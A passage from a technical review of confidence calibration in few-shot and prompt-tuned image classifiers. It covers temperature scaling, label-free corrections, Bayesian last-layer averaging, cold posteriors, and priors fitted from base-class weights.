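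*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) examined this opposite miscalibration in seven prompt-tuning methods. It used 11 datasets and 16 labelled images per base class, as Wang and colleagues did. Reliability diagrams showed underconfidence on the base classes and overconfidence on the new ones. The gap between the two largest logits tended to be too small on base classes and too large on new ones.

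The proposed remedy changes the training loss instead of correcting the finished classifier. For each training image, let $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the class text vectors during tuning, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ those of the original CLIP. Training then minimises

$$\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_1\bigl[-\alpha\,\mathrm{mean}(m) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(m)\bigr] + \lambda_2\bigl[\lVert \mu - \mu_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma - \Sigma_0 \rVert^2\bigr].$$

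The first bracket rewards margins that are large and similar across images, to counter the underconfidence on base classes. The second keeps the text vectors of the classes spread out as they were before tuning, to limit the overconfidence on new classes. The average ECEs for three of the methods, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Base: uncorrected | Base: temperature scaling | Base: new loss | New: uncorrected | New: temperature scaling | New: new loss |
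|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35 | 2.96 | 2.93 | 12.45 | 9.45 | 4.79 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 5.76 | 7.28 | 4.23 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 8.79 | 5.47 | 3.71 | 5.18 | 3.33 |

On new classes, temperature scaling helped CoOp but made the other two methods worse. This agrees with the direct tests by Wang and colleagues but is weaker evidence. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, yet CoOp's accuracy on new classes is 68.3% without it and 66.9% with it, so the two results probably come from different training runs. Temperature scaling also worsened KgCoOp on the base classes, which is surprising because it should work there.

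The second bracket seems to provide most of the benefit on new classes. Adding only the margin term to MaPLe leaves the average of the individual results for ten datasets unchanged at 6.15% (the paper prints an average of 5.09%). With both terms, the average is 4.48%.

In October 2026, Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, measured the same problem in nine prompt-tuning methods on ten datasets. The average ECE with CLIP was 4.54% on base classes and 5.98% on new ones. They attribute the two errors to the angles between text vectors. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors of two classes and $\tau$ is the constant that multiplies the similarities, the ratio of the two classes' probabilities satisfies

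$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 2\tau \sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

Tuning that moves two class vectors close together limits how confidently the classifier can choose between them. Moving a class vector far from its original position can change the logits a lot, which may make the classifier overconfident on new classes.

The inequality alone is a weak explanation of underconfidence. With $\tau = 100$ and an angle of 1 degree, one class can be at most 5.7 times as probable as the other, but at 10 degrees the limit is above 10 million, so the inequality matters only if two class vectors nearly coincide. Ahamed and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between angles and ECE across datasets for the base classes.

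Their experiments with MaPLe support the explanation more directly. A loss term that pushes class vectors apart lowered the ECE on base classes from 3.29% to 2.49% but raised it on new classes from 6.18% to 6.80%. A term that keeps each vector near its original position lowered the ECE on new classes to 4.28% and barely changed it on base classes. Using both terms reduced the average ECE across all nine methods to 3.85% on base classes and 3.86% on new ones. CoOp's ECE on new classes fell from 12.63% to 4.75%. The loss from the February paper gave a slightly lower average ECE on base classes (3.73%) and a slightly higher one on new classes (4.21%). Ahamed and colleagues caution that the gains may shrink with only one labelled image per class.

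### Corrections that need no labels

One can also keep the pretrained model's own temperature, which assumes that adaptation does not change how the gaps between logits relate to accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated, with an average ECE of 3.58% on the base classes and 4.43% on the new classes of the 11 datasets. CoOp keeps the same constant of 100, but its ECE on new classes is almost three times as high because tuning changes the text vectors. KgCoOp penalises the distance between the tuned text vectors and the original ones. Its ECE on new classes is lower than zero-shot CLIP's, but its ECE on base classes is higher, at 6.02%.

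Class names provide another source of information. Wang and colleagues observed that prompt-tuned CLIP is more overconfident on classes whose text vectors lie far from those of the base classes. Their method, distance-aware calibration (DAC), measures the average distance from the predicted class to its five nearest base classes, both before tuning ($d_0$) and after ($d_1$), and divides the logits by

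$$T = e^{\,d_1 - d_0}.$$

If tuning increases the distance from 0.5 to 0.9, the temperature is 1.49. DAC lowered CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84% to 7.00%, slightly below the ECE achieved with a temperature fitted on labelled images of those classes. DAC assumes that a class's movement away from the base classes indicates how overconfident the classifier is, but this does not hold for every method. Ahamed and colleagues report that DAC raised the ECE of MMRL, which was already well calibrated, from 3.72% to 4.95%.

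Tu and colleagues generated validation images from class names. A language model wrote descriptions of each class, and an image generator turned them into pictures with known labels. Fitting the temperature on one picture per class reduced the average ECE on sketches of ImageNet classes from 17% to 7%. This works if the classifier is about as accurate and confident on generated pictures as on real ones.

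Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled images it has to classify, even when it changes the classifier. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested five such methods for CLIP in August 2026. The table shows averages over four altered or unusually difficult versions of ImageNet, on which zero-shot CLIP had an accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 4.97%.

| Method | What it adjusts | Accuracy | ECE uncorrected | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after restoring entropy |
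|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | prompt | 59.8% | 12.09% | 6.74% | 5.64% |
| TPS | class vectors | 63.2% | 28.47% | 14.14% | 8.19% |
| TDA | stored image features | 58.5% | 10.93% | 7.05% | 5.59% |
| DPE | class vectors | 63.9% | 22.37% | 10.80% | 6.68% |
| DLAE | logits | 64.1% | 21.47% | 10.26% | 6.67% |

All five methods improved accuracy but made calibration much worse. Much of the added calibration error came from images whose predicted class did not change. On one of the four datasets, TPT kept the original prediction for 83% of the images, so accuracy on them stayed the same, but it raised their average confidence by 12.9 percentage points and their ECE by 10.5 points.

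The temperatures in the table came from labelled source data. They reduced calibration error on average but sometimes increased it. On artistic renditions, for example, TDA's ECE rose from 1.50% to 10.95% after temperature scaling.

Jiang and colleagues instead compare each adapted prediction with the zero-shot prediction for the same image. If adaptation lowered the entropy, they apply the smallest temperature that restores it. Otherwise, they change nothing. Each image gets its own temperature, and the predicted class stays the same. This gave a lower average ECE than temperature scaling for all five methods, although none became as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP.

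The correction assumes that the zero-shot prediction expresses the right amount of uncertainty. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, zero-shot CLIP was underconfident and had an ECE of 5.07%. DPE raised the confidence and lowered the ECE to 1.69%, but restoring the original entropy raised it to 5.38%. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) also uses zero-shot CLIP as its reference. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) chooses the temperature that makes one model's predictions match another's as closely as possible. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) states the underlying requirement that the reference model be approximately calibrated.

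A last layer trained from scratch on support images has no zero-shot prediction to serve as a reference, because it learns its class vectors only from those few labelled images.

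## How averaging over weights changes predicted probabilities

A Bayesian last layer averages its predictions over the posterior, so it can change a task's probabilities without held-out labels. For two classes, the integral for this average has a simple approximate solution.

### From uncertain weights to an uncertain logit

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Let $w$ be the weight vector of class 1 minus that of class 2. Class 1 then has probability $\sigma(w^\top x)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function. If the posterior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit $a = w^\top x$ is also Gaussian, with mean and variance

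$$m = \mu^\top x, \qquad v = x^\top \Sigma\, x.$$

The predicted probability is the average of $\sigma(a)$ over this distribution. It has no exact formula, but $\sigma(a)$ is close to $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $Z$ lies below $t$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives both curves the same slope at zero. The average of $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that $Z < \lambda a$, or equivalently that $Z - \lambda(a-m) < \lambda m$. The left side is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1+\lambda^2 v$, so

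$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)] \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 v}}\right) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

For a mean logit of 3, the formula is very close to the exact average:

| Variance $v$ | Divisor $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ | Confidence from the formula | Confidence by numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
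| 16 | 2.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The divisor works like a temperature that differs from image to image. It is close to one when the support images determine the logit well, and large when the image's features point in directions that the labels barely constrain. Marković and colleagues describe the corresponding divisor in their method as an input-dependent temperature, and note that ordinary temperature scaling is the special case where the temperature is the same for every image.

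The divisor is always positive, so $m$ keeps its sign and the predicted class stays the same. One can therefore add this kind of averaging to a trained two-class network without losing accuracy, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*.

### Why symmetric averaging cannot correct underconfidence

The divisor is also never below one, so the formula can only lower confidence. This holds exactly, and for any distribution of the logit that is symmetric around a fixed mean $m > 0$. Such a distribution gives equal weight to $m+\varepsilon$ and $m-\varepsilon$, and the average over each pair is

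$$\frac{\sigma(m+\varepsilon)+\sigma(m-\varepsilon)}{2} = \frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\sinh m}{\cosh m + \cosh \varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the right side equals $\sigma(m)$. For any other $\varepsilon$, $\cosh\varepsilon$ is greater than one, so the average is less than $\sigma(m)$ but still above one half. Both inequalities still hold after averaging over all pairs. Symmetric averaging around the same mean logit therefore makes an already underconfident two-class classifier more underconfident.

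Averaging over weights can raise confidence if the posterior mean of the logit is farther from zero than the MAP estimate's logit. Suppose the MAP estimate gives a logit of 2, and thus a confidence of 0.88, but the logit has a posterior mean of 4 and a variance of 4. The averaged confidence is then 0.92. This can happen when the posterior is skewed, because its peak then differs from its mean.

With more than two classes, confidence can rise even without such a shift. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first class's logit is uncertain, equally likely to be 3 higher or 3 lower. The first class's probability is then either 0.93 or 0.03, which averages to 0.48. In general, uncertainty about one class's logit moves that class's probability towards one half, so a probability below one half rises. If only the second class's logit is uncertain by the same amount,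 its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46 and it becomes the predicted class. Averaging can therefore change a multiclass classifier's accuracy, which a temperature can't do. If all logits have equal and independent uncertainty, the probabilities approach $1/K$ as that uncertainty grows.

### When averaged probabilities are calibrated

Lower confidence is only an improvement if it is closer to the truth. The main theoretical argument for posterior averaging is that it gives calibrated probabilities when its assumptions are correct. Suppose that tasks arise in the following way:

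1. Nature draws the weights $W$ of a new task from the prior $p(W)$.
2. It draws the labels of the support images from the likelihood $p(y \mid x, W)$.
3. It draws the label of the query image from the same likelihood, with the same $W$.

Let $q_k$ be the exact posterior prediction for class $k$. By Bayes' rule, $q_k$ is the probability that the query belongs to class $k$, given its features and the support set. Now collect all queries, from all tasks, that receive the same list of probabilities $q = r$. The share of them that belongs to class $k$ is

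$$\mathbb{P}(y^*=k \mid q=r) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{P}(y^*=k \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) \,\big|\, q=r\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\,q_k \mid q=r\,] = r_k.$$

The predicted probabilities are thus fully calibrated over all tasks, although they may be too high in some and too low in others. The argument fails for a MAP estimate, because $p(y^*=k \mid x^*, W_{\mathrm{MAP}})$ is not the probability of class $k$ given the support set.

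A small example shows the size of the difference. It has one support image from each of two classes, with perpendicular unit feature vectors, and a Gaussian prior on $w$ with variance $1/\alpha$ in every direction. The query's feature vector also has unit length, and its dot product is 0.5 with the feature vector of the class 1 support image and 0 with the other. The predicted probabilities of class 1 for the query are as follows.

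| $\alpha$ | MAP estimate | Exact posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

If the tasks come from the assumed prior and likelihood, the last column also gives the share of such queries that belong to class 1. The MAP estimate is then overconfident by 0.01, 0.07 and 0.18.

As the prior widens further, the MAP confidence approaches one, but the average approaches only two thirds. A very wide prior makes nearly all logits so large in magnitude that only their signs matter. Two thirds of the weight vectors that give the support image of class 1 a positive logit also give the query a positive logit.

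Averaging does not guarantee calibration if the prior is wrong. If the true $\alpha$ is 1 but the classifier assumes 0.01, it is overconfident, with an average of 0.66 when only 54% of such queries belong to class 1. If the true $\alpha$ is 0.01 but the classifier assumes 1, it is underconfident, with an average of 0.54 when the true share is 66%. Still, assuming too wide a prior does less harm with averaging than with the MAP estimate, because a hundredfold change in $\alpha$ changes the averaged confidence by 0.12 and the MAP confidence by 0.29.

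A wrong likelihood has a similar effect. If a tenth of all support and query labels are wrong and the classifier assumes that none are, a very wide prior still gives a confidence of 0.67, but only 61% of the queries are labeled class 1. Treating near-identical support images as independent evidence also makes the likelihood wrong.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested the favourable case, where the prior and likelihood are both correct, in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They generated artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior. Sharpening the posterior never improved predictions on these data, as theory predicts.

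### How to approximate the posterior

The exact posterior is rarely available, even for a last layer, so a "Bayesian" result also depends on the approximation.

**The Laplace approximation** places a Gaussian at the MAP estimate and sets its covariance to the inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at that point. For the two-class last layer,

$$H = \alpha I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

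where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1 for support image $i$. The method needs no retraining, but it assumes that the posterior is symmetric around its peak.

This assumption can fail badly with few labels. In the example above, the Laplace approximation with the sigmoid formula gives 0.54, 0.60 and 0.57 instead of 0.54, 0.62 and 0.66. The labels rule out many weight vectors on one side of the peak but few on the other, so the posterior mean lies further from zero than the peak. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the query's mean logit is 3.9 under the exact posterior, but its logit at the MAP estimate is only 1.7. The Laplace approximation keeps nearly the full width of the prior but centres it on the smaller logit, so its confidence falls towards 0.5 as the prior widens. If the assumed prior is right, this makes the classifier underconfident.

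**Variational inference** chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(W)\,\Vert\,p(W)\bigr),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The common mean-field version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, which leaves out correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.9, because the labels determine their sum much better than their difference. The best mean-field approximation gives each a variance of 0.19. For an image with features (1, 1), the logit's variance is then 0.38 instead of 0.2, and for one with features (1, −1) it is 0.38 instead of 3.8. The approximation is too uncertain about images like the labelled ones and far too certain about unusual ones.

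**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) draws weight settings from the posterior itself. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, simulates a ball rolling over it with random pushes, and records the ball's position from time to time. If the simulation runs long enough, the recorded positions follow the exact posterior. Each step requires the gradient over the whole training set, which takes little computation for a last layer with 25 support images but a great deal for a deep network. Stochastic-gradient versions use a random part of the data at each step, which adds noise, so the samples follow the posterior only approximately.

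**Deep ensembles** train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the predicted probabilities. They can find several peaks of the posterior but don't capture its spread around each one. Ensembling doesn't help when only the last layer is trained, on fixed features with weight decay, because the training loss has only one minimum and every run ends with the same weights. Particle methods add a force that pushes the members apart, either in their weights or in their predictions.

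### Cold posteriors

The calibration argument suggests that better approximations of the posterior should give better predictions. Wenzel and colleagues found that deep networks on real data often behave differently. They sampled weights from

$$p_T(W \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \bigl[p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\,p(W)\bigr]^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is a posterior temperature. It applies to the distribution over weights and is unrelated to the temperature that divides logits. At $T=1$, this is the ordinary posterior. A cold posterior, with $T<1$, is more concentrated. If the posterior is Gaussian, lowering $T$ multiplies the logit variance $v$ by $T$. In the example with $m=3$ and $v=16$, a posterior temperature of 0.25 thus raises the confidence from 0.75 to 0.87.

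For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, posterior temperatures below 0.1 gave much better accuracy and NLL than the ordinary posterior ($T=1$), which did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Cooling also improved the Brier score and ECE. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

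This is a problem for the Bayesian argument, because setting the posterior temperature to 0.1 is equivalent to counting every label ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior variance by ten. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

- *Data augmentation.* Augmentation changes the likelihood, because altered copies of an image are not independent observations. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on full training sets, and their paper *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation and that cooling can even hurt. However, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that accounting for augmentation does not remove the effect for every model.
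- *Label noise in the likelihood.* People collect, filter and clean image datasets, so the labels may be more reliable than a softmax likelihood assumes. The primer cites evidence that modelling the noise in the labels correctly removes part of the effect.
- *The prior.* A Gaussian prior on the weights of a deep network may favour implausible functions. The primer cites work in which priors with heavier tails, which allow occasional large weights, weakened the effect.
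- *Approximate inference.* A method that overestimates the spread of the predictions benefits from a sharper posterior, even if the model itself is right.

Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa give a more general account in a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024). They show that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data too loosely. They also show that a cold posterior is itself an ordinary posterior under a different prior and likelihood. If so, the benefit of cooling is evidence that the original prior or likelihood was wrong, rather than evidence against averaging itself.

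*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes how, as $T$ approaches zero, the distribution shrinks to its peaks and the average becomes that of a deep ensemble. When the features are fixed, the distribution over the last layer's weights has only one peak, so the limit is the MAP estimate.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, directly compared the effects of the prior and the inference method. They trained networks on three image datasets, without augmentation, using four shapes of prior and posterior temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The shape of the prior made little difference. Mean-field variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the results for Laplace varied. Approximate inference can therefore produce the effect even without augmentation. But Cheng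 and colleagues kept the parameters of each prior fixed, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of its width, which matters most in a few-shot task.

They recommend tuning the posterior temperature on validation data. In a 1-shot task, the value would have to come from other tasks or from theory.

### Results when labels are plentiful

Many studies compare averaging with temperature scaling on ordinary datasets, where both can use validation labels. One advantage of averaging there is its behaviour on images very unlike the training data. Multiplying an image's features by a large number $c$ multiplies $m$ by $c$ and $v$ by $c^2$, so the averaged confidence approaches a limit below one:

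$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{cm}{\sqrt{1+\pi c^2 v/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With $m=3$ and $v=4$, the limit is 0.92. With any fixed temperature, the confidence instead approaches one. Kristiadi and colleagues proved such a limit for two-class networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), and showed that a Gaussian posterior on the last layer alone is enough to produce it. They also tested it with the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart, using random noise images multiplied by 100. The mean confidence on the noise was 99% for the MAP estimate, 98% after temperature scaling and 51% with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

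Averaging had no such clear advantage on ordinary test images. The ECEs, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 6.7 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 6.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Laplace did better than temperature scaling on two datasets, equally well on one and worse on one. Like temperature scaling, it used held-out labels. Kristiadi and colleagues kept the trained weights as the mean and tuned the prior variance separately to balance a low NLL on validation images against high uncertainty on noise. The variance worked much like a temperature, and they warn that setting it too high makes the network underconfident on ordinary images.

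Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) test averaging more cleanly in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. They trained whole networks with a mean-field variational method, then made predictions from the same posterior in several ways. The mean network uses only the posterior mean of each weight. Sampling averages the predictions of several networks drawn from the posterior. Variance propagation passes a mean and a variance through each layer in a single run. The training method, prior and likelihood are the same in every row of the table, so differences between the mean network and sampling come from averaging alone. The cells give ECE in percent, followed by NLL.

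| Prediction method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ViT | CIFAR-10, very small ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 3.48; 0.89 | 4.64; 0.49 | 6.92; 0.63 |
| Mean network with temperature scaling | 1.34; 0.88 | 2.80; 0.47 | 1.11; 0.58 |
| Average of 4 samples | 1.60; 0.89 | 1.99; 0.46 | 1.21; 0.61 |
| Variance propagation | 1.40; 0.86 | 1.91; 0.42 | 0.91; 0.56 |

Averaging four samples reduced the ECE by more than half in all three cases, to about the level that temperature scaling reached with held-out labels. The NLL improved less, partly because four samples give a noisy average. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy was slightly lower than the mean network's. Variance propagation had the best NLL in all three cases, but it multiplies the variances by factors that Wieczorek and colleagues fitted on held-out labels, so its lead over sampling does not come from averaging alone.

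These posteriors cover every layer, whereas few-shot methods usually treat only the last layer as uncertain. To see how much this omits, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*) replaced each trained network with a linear approximation around its weights and let either all the weights or only those of the last layer vary. In their theory, which covers networks with random weights, letting all the weights vary has an advantage only when the training images far outnumber the features. In their experiments, that advantage disappeared after training.

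They also compared the two versions on regression problems, image datasets up to the size of ImageNet and a small language model, and found no practical difference. The language model classified film reviews, and the spread of its predictions separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.84 for the full version and 0.82 for the last-layer version, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The gap was within the variation between runs, and the last-layer version was ten times faster. Deep ensembles did best on the image tasks but needed far more computation.

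This result is more about ranking predictions by uncertainty than about calibration. Wilson and colleagues consider ECE and NLL flawed or too dependent on accuracy, so for image classification they mainly measured whether uncertain predictions were more often wrong. They also tested their networks on the same classes the networks had learned their features from, so the result may not hold for new classes, which those features may suit less well.

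The variational filter that Marković and colleagues published in October 2026 produced some of the strongest last-layer results against temperature scaling. It updates a Gaussian posterior after each small batch of training images and then widens it slightly. Without the widening, repeated passes through the same images would shrink the variance towards zero, as if each pass brought new evidence. Marković and colleagues trained last layers on frozen DINOv3 networks, which are large ViTs, for five tasks with 1,000 to 76,000 training images.

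With the largest network, the filter had the best accuracy and NLL on all five tasks. On a dataset of car models, its NLL was 0.26, compared with 0.37 for standard training followed by temperature scaling. With the smallest network, the filter had a worse NLL than temperature scaling on three of the five tasks.

The gains are weak evidence about the effect of averaging. The filter divides all of an image's class scores by the same number, which can't change the predicted class, yet accuracy on the car models rose from 88% to 93%. Marković and colleagues attribute the accuracy differences to better mean weights. Their other Bayesian baseline, Variational Bayesian Last Layers, keeps the softmax likelihood and averages over the last-layer weights. With the largest network, its NLL was no lower than temperature scaling's on any of the five tasks.

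The input-dependent divisor seems to help more with unfamiliar images. One test used confidence alone to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the filter wrongly accepted 0.8% of the house numbers, compared with 3.2% for temperature scaling. The filter also separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 images better, but its NLL on CIFAR-100 itself was the worst of the three methods.

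### Choosing the prior from the training data

Empirical Bayes offers a way to set the width of the prior without held-out labels. It chooses the $\alpha$ that gives the highest marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all weights drawn from the prior:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \alpha) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\, p(W \mid \alpha)\, dW.$$

In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with temperature scaling in a model simple enough to analyze exactly, with two classes, Gaussian inputs, random fixed features and a trainable last layer. They derived formulas for very large problems and checked them in simulations. Because they knew the true class probabilities, they calculated the calibration error directly, mostly at a confidence of 0.75.

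| Classifier | How they set the prior or weight decay | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Lowest classification error | Overconfident |
| Posterior average | Lowest classification error | Overconfident |
| Point estimate | Lowest NLL | Better, but over- or underconfident depending on the number of features |
| Posterior average | Highest marginal likelihood | Very close to calibrated |
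| Point estimate with temperature scaling | Lowest classification error | Error of about 0.1 percentage points |

When weight decay was chosen for accuracy, the classifier remained overconfident after averaging over the posterior, and its classification error changed by only about 0.001 percentage points. The choice of prior therefore affected calibration more than the averaging did. The posterior average with the highest marginal likelihood was the best calibrated. Temperature scaling was almost as well calibrated, had a lower classification error and required much less computation, but it needed a validation set.

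The Laplace approximation did not reliably improve calibration in this model. It always lowered confidence, which helped when the point estimate was overconfident but hurt when weight decay chosen by negative log-likelihood had already made the point estimate well calibrated. In some settings, it turned an overconfident classifier into an underconfident one.

These results assume far more labels than a few-shot task provides. In the earlier example with two perpendicular support images, the marginal likelihood is one quarter for every $\alpha$, because the prior is symmetric between the classes and gives each label a probability of one half whatever the prior's width. The labels therefore provide no evidence for one value of $\alpha$ over another. The same holds for a 5-way 1-shot task with perpendicular features, where the marginal likelihood is always $(1/5)^5$.

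Real feature vectors usually overlap, which can make the result worse. If the two support images have a dot product of 0.5, the marginal likelihood falls from one quarter for a very narrow prior to one sixth for a very wide one. Choosing the prior width that maximises the marginal likelihood would therefore shrink all the weights to zero and give every query a probability of 0.5. The prior width for a 1-shot task has to be set using something other than the task's own labels.

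## Learning a prior for new classes from the weights of old ones

The base classes can supply the width of the prior. A trained network already has a weight vector for each base class, estimated from hundreds of images, and these vectors show what the weights of a class typically look like. In *One-Shot Learning in Discriminative Neural Networks*, Burgess, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2017) fitted a Gaussian to such vectors and used it as the prior for new classes, but they reported only accuracy. Bauer and colleagues developed the idea further and presented it at a workshop on Bayesian deep learning in December 2017. Their study appears to be the first to apply the calibration measures that Guo and colleagues published earlier that year to probabilistic few-shot learning.

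### The four phases

Świątkowski (2017), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for K-Shot Learning*, a dissertation by one of the study's co-authors, sets out the procedure:

1. Train a network on the base classes in the usual way. Freeze the feature extractor and keep the last-layer weight vectors $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_{80}$, one for each of 80 base classes.
2. Treat these vectors as data and fit a probability distribution $p(w \mid \theta)$ to them.
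3. For a new task, use this distribution as the prior for the weight vector of each new class, and combine it with the likelihood of the support labels.
4. Predict the query labels, either by averaging over the posterior or with the MAP estimate.

The posterior in the third phase is

$$p(W \mid \mathcal{D}, \theta) \;\propto\; \prod_{c=1}^{N} p(w_c \mid \theta)\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, W).$$

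The first product comes from the base classes and the second from the task's own labels. Bauer and colleagues describe this as two kinds of transfer, one of features and one of information about what classes look like. Transfer of class information depends on the assumption that the weight vectors of old and new classes come from the same distribution.

### How the old weights set the regularisation

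The simplest choice in the second phase is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and no correlations:

$$p(w \mid \theta) = \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{80\,d}\sum_{c=1}^{80} \lVert \tilde w_c \rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Setting the mean to zero loses nothing here. If every new class had the same prior mean $\mu$, each logit would gain the same amount $\mu^\top x$, and the softmax would not change. The old weights also average to zero if the base network has finished training with weight decay on its last layer. The gradients of the NLL with respect to the class vectors always sum to zero, so at the minimum the gradients of the penalty, and hence the vectors themselves, must sum to zero too.

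As with any Gaussian prior of this kind, the MAP estimate for a new task is logistic regression with weight decay, also called an L2 penalty. The penalty here is $\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert W \rVert^2$. If one writes it as $\tfrac{1}{C}\lVert W \rVert^2$, where a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation, then

$$C = 2\sigma^2.$$

The factor of two depends on how the software defines its penalty. In a program that minimises $\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert^2 + C \cdot \mathrm{NLL}(W)$, setting $C = \sigma^2$ gives the same prior. Bauer's later thesis, *Advances in Probabilistic Modelling*, links the method to "automatically regularised softmax regression".

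The rule needs no validation data from the task because $\sigma^2$ is known before the first support image arrives. In the earlier example of a 5-way 1-shot task with perpendicular support images, old weights with a variance of 1, 10 or 100 would give a $C$ of 2, 20 or 200 and a confidence of 0.27, 0.49 or 0.72 on the query image. The five support labels can't distinguish between these three classifiers, but 80 256-entry weight vectors provide 20,480 numbers for estimating $\sigma^2$. If the entries were independent and Gaussian, the estimate would be accurate to about 1%. The greater uncertainty is whether the variance of the old weights is also right for the new ones.

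### The *mini*ImageNet experiment

Bauer and colleagues trained their network on 80 classes of *mini*ImageNet and kept the other 20 as new classes. Chen and colleagues had used 16 of those 80 for validation, but this method does not need validation classes to set $C$. Bauer and colleagues tested on 600 random 5-way tasks with 15 query images per class. With the isotropic prior and a MAP estimate, accuracy was 56.3% with one labelled image per class, 73.9% with five and 78.5% with ten.

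They also measured how ECE and the log-likelihood of the query labels (the negative of the NLL) change with $C$. Both have to be poor when $C$ is very small or very large. As $C$ approaches zero, the probability of every class approaches 0.2, so a 1-shot classifier that is right 56% of the time is underconfident by about 36 percentage points. As $C$ grows without limit, a classifier that fits all its support images becomes certain of nearly every prediction, and at the same accuracy it is overconfident by about 44 points. The useful values lie in between. Bauer and colleagues describe their method's classifiers as well calibrated.

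Their alternative was to choose $C$ by cross-validation, which is impossible with one image per class and imprecise with five. On a 5-way 5-shot task, five-fold cross-validation evaluates each value of $C$ on only 25 predictions, one per labelled image. $C$ should be about as hard to estimate from so few labels as a temperature. Each fold also trains on four images per class instead of five, so cross-validation selects $C$ for a slightly smaller training set than the final classifier uses.

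Cross-validation can also optimise the wrong measure. On CIFAR-100, Świątkowski compared several fitted priors with logistic regression whose L2 penalty had been tuned for performance. The tuned regression was still among the worst calibrated methods, and regression without a penalty was worse. An isotropic Gaussian prior produces the same type of classifier with a different $C$, so a strength that works well for accuracy can give poor probabilities. Guo and colleagues had found the same for weight decay in a full network.

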